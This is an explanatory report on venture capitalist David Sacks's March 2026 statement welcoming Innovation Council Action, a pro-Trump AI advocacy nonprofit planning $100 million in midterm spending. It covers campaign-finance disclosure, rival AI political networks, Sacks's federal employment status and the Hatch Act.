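# David Sacks's backing of Innovation Council Action in the 2026 US midterms

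## Who is David Sacks, and what kind of group is Innovation Council Action?

Innovation Council Action is a US advocacy nonprofit that promotes President Donald Trump's agenda on artificial intelligence (AI). On March 29, 2026, it announced a campaign for that November's midterm elections, which decide control of both houses of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) put the budget at $100 million. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, publicly welcomed the campaign. He had just given up the title of White House "AI and crypto czar" but still advised the president.

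### David Sacks

Sacks made his career in Silicon Valley. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and then founded Yammer, a social network for workplaces, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests in young technology companies. He also has a large audience outside the industry through *All-In*, a business and technology podcast he hosts with three other investors.

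Sacks gave money in support of Hillary Clinton in 2016 and of Ron DeSantis, a rival of Trump's for the Republican nomination, in 2023. In June 2024 he hosted a Trump fundraiser at his San Francisco home. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley, and as a close associate of JD Vance, now the vice president.

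President-elect Trump chose Sacks for the new post of czar on December 5, 2024. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across many agencies. Trump wrote that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory body he now co-chairs with Michael Kratsios.

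Sacks took the czar's job as a special government employee (SGE), a temporary federal employee whom the government expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. SGEs can keep their private careers and work under looser ethics rules than regular staff. Lai and Lowenkron reported that the appointment would not require Sacks to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. Conflict-of-interest rules still applied, so he would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings.

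### Taylor Budowich and the group

The public leader of Innovation Council Action is Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump political operative. He was a senior adviser to Trump's 2020 campaign. He later founded MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump in the 2024 election, and its sister nonprofit, Securing American Greatness. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. After Trump won, Budowich became a White House deputy chief of staff, a post he left in September 2025.

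Most of that biography comes from Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, a hostile but detailed account. It also reports that Budowich directed more than $200,000 of radio and social media advertising to build the crowd in Washington on January 6, 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol. The money came from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune, and passed through a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors. Her role became public only after Budowich lost a lawsuit to keep his bank records from the congressional committee investigating the attack.

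The new group's organisers incorporated it in Utah in 2025. In November, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that the corporate filing lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures. Budowich speaks for the group, but his name is not on the filing. Craft said that it is neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

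There is no public information about who funds Innovation Council Action, according to Popular Information, although the article's headline attributes the campaign to "the AI industry". Industry funding is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess, given how much AI companies and investors were already spending on the 2026 elections.

Much of that spending concerns preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. California and several other states have passed AI laws, and AI companies fear a patchwork of strict and differing rules. They want a single federal standard instead. This position mirrors Trump's, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Trump has signed an executive order to help quash state AI safety laws, according to a Bloomberg story on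 ArcaMax, but such an order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute. Broad and lasting preemption needs an act of Congress, so anyone who wants it has a reason to care who wins congressional seats.

### Where a $1 million gift can go

American law treats political money differently depending on who receives it. Suppose a rich person has $1 million to spend in spring 2026 and wants to help candidates who favour Trump's AI agenda.

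A candidate's own campaign is the most direct recipient of a $1 million gift, but it must turn most of the money away. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, lists a limit of $3,500 per election for an individual donor. The primary and the general election count separately, as Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains, so the campaign may keep $7,000. The donor could still give $7,000 to each of 142 candidates, because the Supreme Court struck down the cap on a donor's total giving in 2014. Corporations may not give to these campaigns at all.

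Each campaign must report the gift to the FEC. For anyone who gives more than $200, the report includes the donor's name, address, occupation and employer. Congressional campaigns file these reports quarterly, and the FEC must post them online within 48 hours of receiving them, or within 24 hours if they are filed electronically. A voter who looks up the candidate a few months later can find the donor.

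A super PAC can accept the whole $1 million, and could accept it from a corporation or a union as well. But the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* states that such a committee may not contribute to candidates, in cash or in kind, or coordinate its advertising with them. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000. It must then file quarterly or monthly reports with the FEC, which name the donor just as a campaign's reports would.

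The super PAC must also report its independent expenditures, and faster. These are payments for messages that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and that the candidate had no part in. Until 20 days before an election, a group must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019). After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

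The disclosure system works fairly well when donors give in their own names. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development and light regulation, raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. By mid-April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) had reported from the group's filing that all of it came from the venture capital firm a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

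Innovation Council Action has the third legal form open to our donor, a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It too can accept the full $1 million. It does not have to report the donation to the FEC when it arrives, because it is not legally a political committee. It must report once it spends on elections, and how much the public then learns depends on what it buys.

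If the nonprofit spends the $1 million on lobbying, policy papers or videos in praise of American AI, it reports nothing to the FEC. If it makes independent expenditures, it must report them once they pass $250 for a given election in a calendar year, on a form described in the FEC's *Other filers*, and it faces the same 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines as a super PAC. It must also name some of its donors. The FEC used to require this only for donors who gave to fund the particular ad, which almost no donor does. A federal court rejected that reading of the law in 2018 and an appeals court agreed in 2020, so groups that buy such ads must now disclose more of their donors.

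Groups have to disclose less about ads that mention a candidate without asking for a vote. Such ads are called "electioneering communications" if they run on broadcast, cable or satellite within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Once a group has spent more than $10,000 on them in a year, it must file a report with the FEC by the end of the next day. The report only has to name donors who gave $1,000 or more specifically to further such ads, a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2016. A donor can therefore avoid being named by giving for general purposes. Online videos that praise a candidate without asking for a vote aren't covered by the definition at all.

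The nonprofit can also pass the $1 million to a super PAC, which must report the gift. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor. The individual who supplied the money is not named in the filing. This is the classic route for what Americans call dark money, political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. The term is a journalist's label with no legal standing, and it applies to groups on every side of the AI debate. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million in hand in April 2026, according to Axios. Its only disclosed donor was the AI company Anthropic, which had given $20 million.

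Such groups directly buy only a small share of election ads. The FEC (2025) counted $4.43 billion in independent expenditures for the 2023–2024 cycle, of which super PACs spent $2.72 billion. Spenders that were not political committees, including 501(c)(4)s, companies, unions and individuals, reported about $86 million, or 2 percent. The FEC's total excludes policy advertising, and it counts money that a nonprofit gives to a super PAC as the super PAC's spending.

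The reporting duties remained in force, but there was also some doubt about enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (July 2025) noted that the FEC had only three commissioners left, one short of the four votes needed for any major enforcement decision.

### The annual return and the limit on election work

A 501(c)(4) must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and the public may inspect it. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes two relevant schedules. One covers political activity, including what the group spent on campaigns, the name of every political organisation it paid, and the amounts. The other covers large contributions, generally those of $5,000 or more. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has had to list only the size of each contribution, and it keeps the contributors'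 names in its own files in case the IRS asks for them.

The return for our example would therefore show that somebody gave $1 million, but not who. A group that keeps its books by the calendar year also wouldn't file its 2026 return until 2027, after the elections.

In return for this privacy, a 501(c)(4) accepts a limit that super PACs don't face. It may lobby without limit for its social welfare purpose, but under IRS rules political activity must not be its primary activity. The IRS sets no percentage for this. According to Chung, it considers all the facts of a group's work, including money, staff and volunteer time, the use of buildings and equipment, and the purpose of each activity. Journalists often simplify the rule to "less than half", as Transformer does in its account of Innovation Council Action. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of public comments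 and never finished them, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones.

The courts have made the test even less certain. The statute requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which the Treasury has long read as "primarily". In 2024 a federal appeals court held that it did not have to defer to that reading, and applied a test that rules out any substantial purpose other than social welfare. This test is stricter in theory, but few decisions have worked out what it would mean for political activity.

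Election spending is also taxed, but the tax is usually small. The group pays 21 percent of its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is less. A nonprofit that spent our donor's entire $1 million on campaign ads and earned $10,000 in interest that year would owe $2,100.

In 1967 the IRS denied 501(c)(4) status to an organisation whose primary activity was rating candidates, even though it used non-partisan criteria. That ruling has some bearing on Innovation Council Action, which planned a scorecard rating lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda to guide its decisions on whom to support and oppose. A scorecard of sitting members probably doesn't endanger 501(c)(4) status if it is one activity among several, but a group that did little else in an election year would be closer to the 1967 case.

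The limit also makes it awkward to spend most of $100 million on elections through a 501(c)(4) alone. Grants from the nonprofit to a super PAC would not avoid the limit, since they generally count as political activity too. Groups usually set up a super PAC alongside the nonprofit and have donors give to it directly, under their own names. Budowich had run such a pair for Trump in 2024, and according to Hashim, the expectation in March 2026 was that Innovation Council Action would add a super PAC too.

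## What was announced in March 2026, and what did Sacks say?

Innovation Council Action introduced itself through the press, starting with an Axios report on Sunday, March 29, 2026. The New York Times and Fox News published their own reports the same day, and Bloomberg Government followed on Monday.

### The pledge and the scorecard

In *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, Macias (2026) reported for Fox that the group planned to spend more than $100 million, slightly above Bloomberg's figure. Macias also reported that the group had opened an office in Washington and had been raising money since late 2025. Neither report gave the amount raised so far, and Budowich said he did not plan to name contributors, so outsiders could not check the $100 million pledge. Leading the Future had also announced a $100 million budget when it launched in August 2025,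 but its super PAC files public reports with the FEC, and its first-quarter filing showed about $51 million in the bank.

Reports differ on how much of the scorecard existed at launch. Macias, citing Axios, wrote that the group had developed it, while Bloomberg wrote that it was still being compiled. In mid-April, according to Axios, the group was still only planning to use it. None of the three gave the criteria or any lawmaker's score. The scorecard rates only sitting lawmakers, so the group would need another test for challengers.

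Macias wrote that the group would support candidates who favour deregulation and oppose those who want stricter AI rules. Some Democrats would pass that test, but Popular Information described the group as dedicated to boosting Republicans. Budowich talked about loyalty to Trump, telling Fox that "the cavalry is coming" to help policymakers "who stand with the president" and that the group would "hold accountable the ones who don't".

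That warning also applied to Republicans. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's main budget bill. The ban failed in the Senate after members of both parties opposed it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...*. Anyone who wanted Congress to pass a ban had to win over some Republicans too.

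The New York Times reported that the group was expected to add a super PAC, and Hashim cites that report. The launch came at an awkward time for AI's supporters. On the Monday, as Bloomberg noted, Quinnipiac published a poll in which more than half of Americans thought AI would probably do more harm than good.

### Sacks's statement

In the two sentences quoted by the press, Sacks predicted that Innovation Council would "play a critical role" in promoting the "innovation agenda championed by President Trump and this administration" and added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture." Transformer reported that the statement accompanied the announcement, so Sacks presumably knew about the launch beforehand.

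It is unclear whom Sacks meant by "we". The only people he had just mentioned were Trump and "this administration", and "this" is the word an insider would use, so the natural reading is that he was welcoming the group on the administration's behalf. But he had said three days earlier that his term as czar was over, and there is no sign in the coverage that anyone at the White House had asked him to speak for it. He could also have meant PCAST, the advisory council he co-chairs, or everyone who likes Trump's AI policy. Bloomberg Government and Popular Information both printed the sentence without explaining the pronoun.

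Sacks welcomed the group's support for what he called "we", but he offered the group no help of his own. He didn't ask anyone to donate, and he didn't name a candidate or party. Nor did he mention the elections, unless he meant them by "this important juncture". He could equally have been thinking of Congress, which had received the White House's proposals for a national AI law nine days before.

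Most outlets reversed this and described Sacks as supporting the group. Macias wrote that he "championed" it. Bloomberg wrote that it "has the backing of" Sacks, and Axios later called it a group "backed by" him. Popular Information and Transformer used "endorsement" and "endorsed", and Transformer's June article also used "welcomed".

"Backed" is the most misleading of these words because in reporting on campaign money it usually means "paid for". Bloomberg's article used it that way in its second paragraph, where it described a rival group as "backed by billionaires" who were its donors. A reader could easily conclude that Sacks was a donor too. Neither Macias and Bloomberg nor the later articles in Popular Information and Transformer reported that he had given money to Innovation Council Action or raised money for it. This doesn't prove that he gave nothing, since the group keeps its donors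 secret. Craft Ventures later denied being a donor, but its denial covers the firm and not Sacks personally.

"Welcomed" is the safest verb because Sacks used it. "Endorsed" is also fair, because publicly saying that a group will "play a critical role" is a form of praise. "Championed" suggests sustained advocacy, and two sentences are weak evidence of that, unless Fox had information it didn't publish.

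### Why Trump's allies wanted their own group

Trump's allies already had an industry network, Leading the Future, that agreed with them about AI. When it launched, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Wall Street Journal report that its position would mostly align with Sacks's. Some of its largest donors were also major Trump donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz both gave millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024, according to Popular Information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025.

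The disagreement was about Leading the Future's support for both Republicans and Democrats. The group is led by Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. They hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties, as Sledge explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

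In October 2025 NBC News quoted an unnamed White House official as saying that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team". The official said donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and that the White House was monitoring who was involved. *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*, a trade-press account of the dispute, adds that Leading the Future had launched without consulting the White House, and that officials were angry because its money could help Democrats regain seats.

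A Democrat in a swing district who supports a single national AI law would be as good for an AI investor as a Republican with the same view, and perhaps better, since a law with support from both parties is harder to repeal. But that candidate would still be a threat to the White House, because Democrats needed to gain only three seats to control the House, where they could block Trump's agenda and investigate his administration.

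Leading the Future was willing to run ads on opposite sides of MAGA, Trump's political movement, to suit both parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Utah ad that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas ad that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

The network tried to repair relations. It pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida, which Popular Information says was reportedly a gesture to the White House. By mid-March it had spent about $2.9 million supporting Republicans and $2.5 million supporting Democrats, plus $2.3 million attacking Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. Its ties to Trump's donors also drew criticism on the left. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter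 urging Democrats to refuse the network's help because "Donald Trump's biggest backers" were paying for it.

Popular Information and Transformer both present Innovation Council Action as a response to the White House's complaint. This is plausible, since the group began raising money around the time of the NBC report, its leader had just left the White House, and he promised to support people who stood with the president. But neither outlet quotes anyone from the group or the White House saying that was why it was founded.

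Leading the Future's money did little to help Democrats in close races. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts three competitive races that the group entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. It supported the Republican in each, and all three lost. Outside the safe seats, its only winning candidate was Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida. The White House couldn't have known this when it warned donors in October 2025, and the warning may have been part of the reason for the result.

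### How the group compares with other AI networks

Meta has its own super PACs and a narrower goal. It wants to stop state AI bills it considers onerous, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which works nationwide, and $20 million to a California-only group. Forge the Future, a smaller super PAC, backs Republicans, and another, Making Our Tomorrow, backs Democrats. Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million, as Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

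Public First, on the other side of the regulation debate, wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI, and wants both parties to support those rules. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic, its main known donor, would have to follow any such safety rules itself.

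| Network | Stated aim | Known large donors | Whom it supports | Money | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Council Action | Promote Trump's AI agenda | None disclosed | Politicians who back that agenda | At least $100 million pledged | Macias; Bloomberg Government |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national law | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Both parties | Over $140 million raised by April; just over $20 million left in November | Axios; Gage; Stan |
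| Meta's super PACs | Fewer strict state AI laws | Meta | Both parties | $65 million given, $25 million refunded | Axios; Anastasakos |
| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | Anthropic, $40 million | Both parties | Over $50 million held by the nonprofit in April | Gage; Axios |

Innovation Council Action is the only one of the four organised around a single politician and the only one with no known donors, although the others do not disclose all their funding either. Leading the Future, for example, has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which need not name its donors. It had about $50 million in August and was planning advertisements in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

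Public First's disclosure has a similar gap. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections. The nonprofit still gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That money may have come from other donors, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name them. The network's super PACs do name their donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who together gave more than $2 million.

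If Innovation Council Action had spent its whole $100 million pledge on congressional races, it would have outspent all the AI super PACs combined. Together they spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites, or $72.3 million according to a different tracker that Gage uses. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog that opposes unlimited political spending, uses a broader measure that includes gifts to nonprofits. It found that AI developers and a few rich individuals had given over $180 million by late September, and the pledge is more than half of that.

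None of these totals is exact. For the South Carolina race alone, Gage found $3.2 million of Leading the Future's spending in federal records and $4.8 million in press reports. Both trackers' totals also predate the post-election reports due at the FEC on December 3.

The industry raised more than its opponents but spent less of it on candidates. In Gage's figures, super PACs that favour AI safety rules or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, while the industry's own spent $27.9 million. One race accounts for much of this. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on Bores's Democratic primary in New York, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Public First spent most of that $21.3 million, but Bores lost to a Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety.

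By autumn the industry's donors were pulling back. Meta's refunds came in July and August. According to Anastasakos, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

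## Was Sacks still a White House adviser when he backed the group?

Sacks was still advising the president when he welcomed Innovation Council Action, but only as co-chair of PCAST, an unpaid council made up mostly of people from outside the government. It is not publicly known whether that post made him a federal employee.

### Five days in March

On Wednesday, March 25, Trump appointed the council's first 13 members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as co-chairs. An unnamed senior adviser to the president thought Sacks would keep the czar's job too, saying in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar".

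Sacks contradicted this the next day on Bloomberg Television. He said he had been given 130 days as an SGE and that "We've now used up that time", according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. An administration official then confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he would no longer serve as czar. That confirmation is stronger evidence than the senior adviser's remark, which came earlier and reads like a compliment. None of these accounts gives the formal last day of his appointment, so in theory he could still have been an SGE when the group launched that Sunday.

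Sacks had been both AI and crypto czar and co-chair of PCAST since early 2025, although several outlets described the change as a move from one job to the other. Trump re-established PCAST that January, and the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) that the czar would co-chair it. The caption of a press photograph from the Davos meeting in January 2026, published in Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up*, already calls him the council's chairman.

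For more than a year, though, the council he chaired had almost no other members. In a letter apparently written before the appointments, the Office of Representative Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, complained that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership. The newest material on the White House science office's website dated from 2021. In March 2026, Sacks gave up the czar's post but remained chair of the council, which now had other members.

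### How the 130 days add up

An SGE's 130-day limit applies to any period of 365 consecutive days. The Office of Government Ethics, which issues ethics guidance for the executive branch, counts every day on which an SGE receives pay or does more than trivial work. It sets no clear minimum number of hours, as Fortune (2025) noted in an article about Elon Musk, who was also an SGE. A morning of calls from California can therefore count as a full day.

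Sacks began work around January 20, 2025, and announced his exit about 430 days later. That period contains just under 300 working days, so a full-time official would have reached the limit less than halfway through.

In a letter to Sacks dated September 17, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and seven other lawmakers calculated that he would have reached his 130-day limit on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They did not allege that he had passed the limit, but they asked for a list of the days he had worked. They also asked whether he took meetings or answered emails for the White House while in California, and who was counting his days.

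The lawmakers quoted a partial answer from the San Francisco Standard. Craft Ventures had told the newspaper that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House held that only the days he worked as czar counted. It did not respond to a reporter's question about the letter, according to Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks*.

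The White House is right that an SGE's days at a private firm don't count, however many there are. Its reply is weaker where Craft suggests that Sacks's location mattered. Someone who runs AI policy for a president probably gets calls about it on most weekdays, and a day in San Francisco with a few substantial calls should have counted.

These figures don't establish that Sacks broke the 130-day limit. The letter was dated the 167th business day of the administration, so he would have had to work at least 131 of those days, or nearly four in every five, to exceed the limit by then. If he worked half of each week, he had used only about 85 days. Over the full 430 calendar days, 130 days of work averages a little more than two a week, which fits Craft's account.

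It is harder to say whether the limit forced him out in March 2026, because that depends on what he meant by "used up". If he meant 130 days in total since the inauguration, he still had a few left. Any days he worked before March 27, 2025 fell outside the most recent 365, and he was certainly working then. Fox Business has photographs of him in the Oval Office on January 23 and at a White House cryptocurrency summit on March 7. If he had worked 130 days within the most recent 365, he had run out, and his total since the inauguration was higher than 130.

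In the interview, Sacks spoke of an allowance for "the first year of the Trump administration". That year ended in January 2026, and the White House could then have considered him for another. Exceeding the allowance wouldn't have ended his appointment automatically. Fortune found no explicit penalty for doing so. It quoted a Commerce Department briefing under which a special government employee who unexpectedly passes 130 days keeps that status for the rest of the period, and officials should reconsider it for the next one.

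Sacks's comments on the US war with Iran may also have influenced the timing. Earlier in March, he had said on his podcast that the United States should find a way out of the war, and Trump had told reporters that Sacks hadn't spoken to him about it. TechCrunch's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) noted that Sacks didn't directly address whether his comments had played a part. There is no evidence that they did, and he had been citing the 130-day limit through his firm for months.

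### What he gave up and what he kept

The czar's power came mostly from closeness to the president. When Trump created the post, Lai and Lowenkron reported that the czar would be a link between him, Congress and the federal agencies. The post also had some formal duties. In his January 2025 order on AI, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, Trump directed the czar, officially the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, to help write a national AI action plan within 180 days. The White House published the plan, which had more than 90 policy measures, that July. Reuters reporter Nandita Bose wrote that Sacks also presided over a loosening of limits on shipping AI chips to China.

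A PCAST co-chair has no comparable role in running policy. The council studies subjects, writes reports and makes recommendations, which the president may ignore. Sacks presented the change as a broadening of his role, telling Bloomberg that he could now make recommendations on "an expanded range of technology topics". The council would also cover semiconductors, quantum computing and nuclear power. According to the TechCrunch article, however, he would be much further from the centre of power, without the direct line to Trump he had as czar.

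The record of earlier councils gives some support to that view. Barack Obama's council produced 36 reports in eight years, and TechCrunch counted two that led to concrete policy changes, one of which opened the market for over-the-counter hearing aids. Trump's first-term council took nearly three years to get its first members and had little influence.

The new council has much richer and better-connected members. The American Institute of Physics' news service reported that almost all 13 were current or former chief executives of major technology companies (Taylor 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). They include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist, compared with eight of the 15 on Trump's first-term council. Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, both linked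 to other AI networks in the midterms, are also members.

Sacks also kept some official access. Trump's order re-establishing the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agency heads to give PCAST scientific and technological information when its co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law allows. The co-chairs may also request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters.

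He also still had a part in the policy that Innovation Council Action was set up to promote. He told Bloomberg that the council would focus early on advancing the White House's March 2026 framework, which asks Congress for a single national approach to AI regulation. He was no longer the czar when he welcomed Innovation Council Action three days later.

### Is a PCAST co-chair a government employee?

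The answer affects which rules on political activity applied to Sacks that Sunday, but it isn't clear from the public documents. His lack of pay doesn't show whether he was an SGE, because SGEs can be unpaid. His description of PCAST on X as a "body of external advisors" doesn't show this either, because the government often hires outside experts as SGEs to advise it.

Members of federal advisory committees are usually special government employees if they serve as individual experts, and usually not if they represent an industry or another outside interest. The order describes PCAST's outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", which could cover both groups. It allows them travel expenses under the rules for people "serving intermittently in the government service". This hints that they count as employees, but the provision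 concerns expenses and doesn't define their status.

Sacks's own case is odder because he isn't in one of the seats for outside members. The order reserves the two co-chair positions for the president's science assistant and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, both government posts. Sacks may have kept the title of Special Advisor after he stopped working as czar, in which case he was probably still a federal employee. Or Trump may have let him remain co-chair without the title, which a president can do by changing his own order. In October, the White House's web page for the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still listed the January 2025 order as the council's basis.

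If Sacks is an SGE on PCAST, his days of council work count towards the same 130-day limit. The council meets only occasionally, so this work would probably use few days, but even a few would be hard to reconcile with his explanation that he left the czar's post because he had none left.

His personnel form, which records a federal employee's appointments and departures, is the document most likely to settle the matter. Warren and the other lawmakers asked him for a copy in September 2025. A current form, or a White House statement about the status of PCAST's members, would show whether he was in government service on March 29.

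### Which labels were accurate?

Reports on the group called Sacks a "White House AI advisor", "an AI adviser to the president" or a recently departed czar. "An AI adviser to the president" was accurate, because PCAST advises the president on subjects that include AI. He had also recently left the czar post, but a reader who saw only that description might think he no longer had any ties to the administration.

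"White House AI advisor" is the least reliable of these labels. Most readers would take it to mean a member of the president's staff, and Sacks had just given up the job that came closest to that. The label would be literally correct only if he had kept the Special Advisor title.

Other outlets also had trouble with his title. Scientific American (2026) called him "Trump's AI czar" in an article first published on March 26, the day he announced his exit. Two weeks later, *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026), in a scientific societies' newsletter, gave his title as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. It followed the wording of Trump's order, so it isn't independent evidence that he had kept the title. By June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) was using the past tense. The fullest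 label came from a critical watchdog, the Revolving Door Project, whose July profile, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, listed him as both former czar and PCAST co-chair.

In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a "top Trump adviser on AI". The phrase described his influence more than his title, and it was fair because he was defending the president's approach in national interviews and nobody had replaced him as czar.

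### His position since then

The czar's post stayed empty for just over six months. On September 19, as alarm about AI grew in Washington, Trump said he would appoint a new czar. CNBC's *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) noted that the appointee would be Trump's second AI czar and that Sacks had moved to an "external advisory position". In the Semafor column *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, Gold (2026) called the promise an attempt to counter the industry's bad publicity.

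On October 4, Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton also leads a new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other officials Trump named to the force, and Sacks is not among them. It is unclear whether Clayton also took over the title of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Under the January 2025 order, that title would make him PCAST's co-chair in place of Sacks.

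As of early December 2026, Sacks appears to still be co-chair, the post he held when he welcomed the group. NPR noted that he had become co-chair when it reported Clayton's appointment, and there is no public sign that he has left since. His post may end soon, because the council expires on January 23, 2027 unless Trump extends it.

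## Does federal law let a presidential adviser promote an election group?

Federal law allows it in some circumstances, and Sacks's statement about Innovation Council Action was probably legal. The main law is the Hatch Act of 1939, which limits the partisan political activity of federal employees in the executive branch. Regular employees may not raise money for an election group even when off duty, but special government employees may. The Act doesn't apply to advisers whom the government doesn't employ. It is unclear whether Sacks was still a special government employee on March 29, but he had not been a regular employee, and he praised the group without asking anyone for money.

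### What the Act forbids

CREW's *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* explains that Congress passed the Hatch Act to reject the "spoils system", in which election winners rewarded their supporters with government jobs. CREW, a Washington ethics watchdog, files many complaints under the Act with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the federal agency that interprets and enforces it. OSC is unrelated to the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints for sensitive criminal investigations.

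The Act covers all civilian employees of the executive branch except the president and vice president. At all times, even on leave, a regular employee may not:

- use official authority or influence to affect an election, for example by using an official title while campaigning or by pressing subordinates to volunteer;
- ask for, accept or receive political contributions, apart from a narrow exception for the political funds of some federal unions and employee organisations;
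- run for office in a partisan election;
- encourage or discourage political activity by anyone with business pending before the employee's office, such as an applicant for a licence or the target of an investigation.

The rule on pending business would bar an official who handles export licences from urging a chipmaker with a pending application to support a super PAC, or from warning it away from one. The unnamed White House official's warning to Leading the Future's donors in October 2025 was arguably closer to what the Act forbids than anything Sacks said in March. But the rule applies only to people with business before the official's own office, and there is no evidence that any of the donors did.

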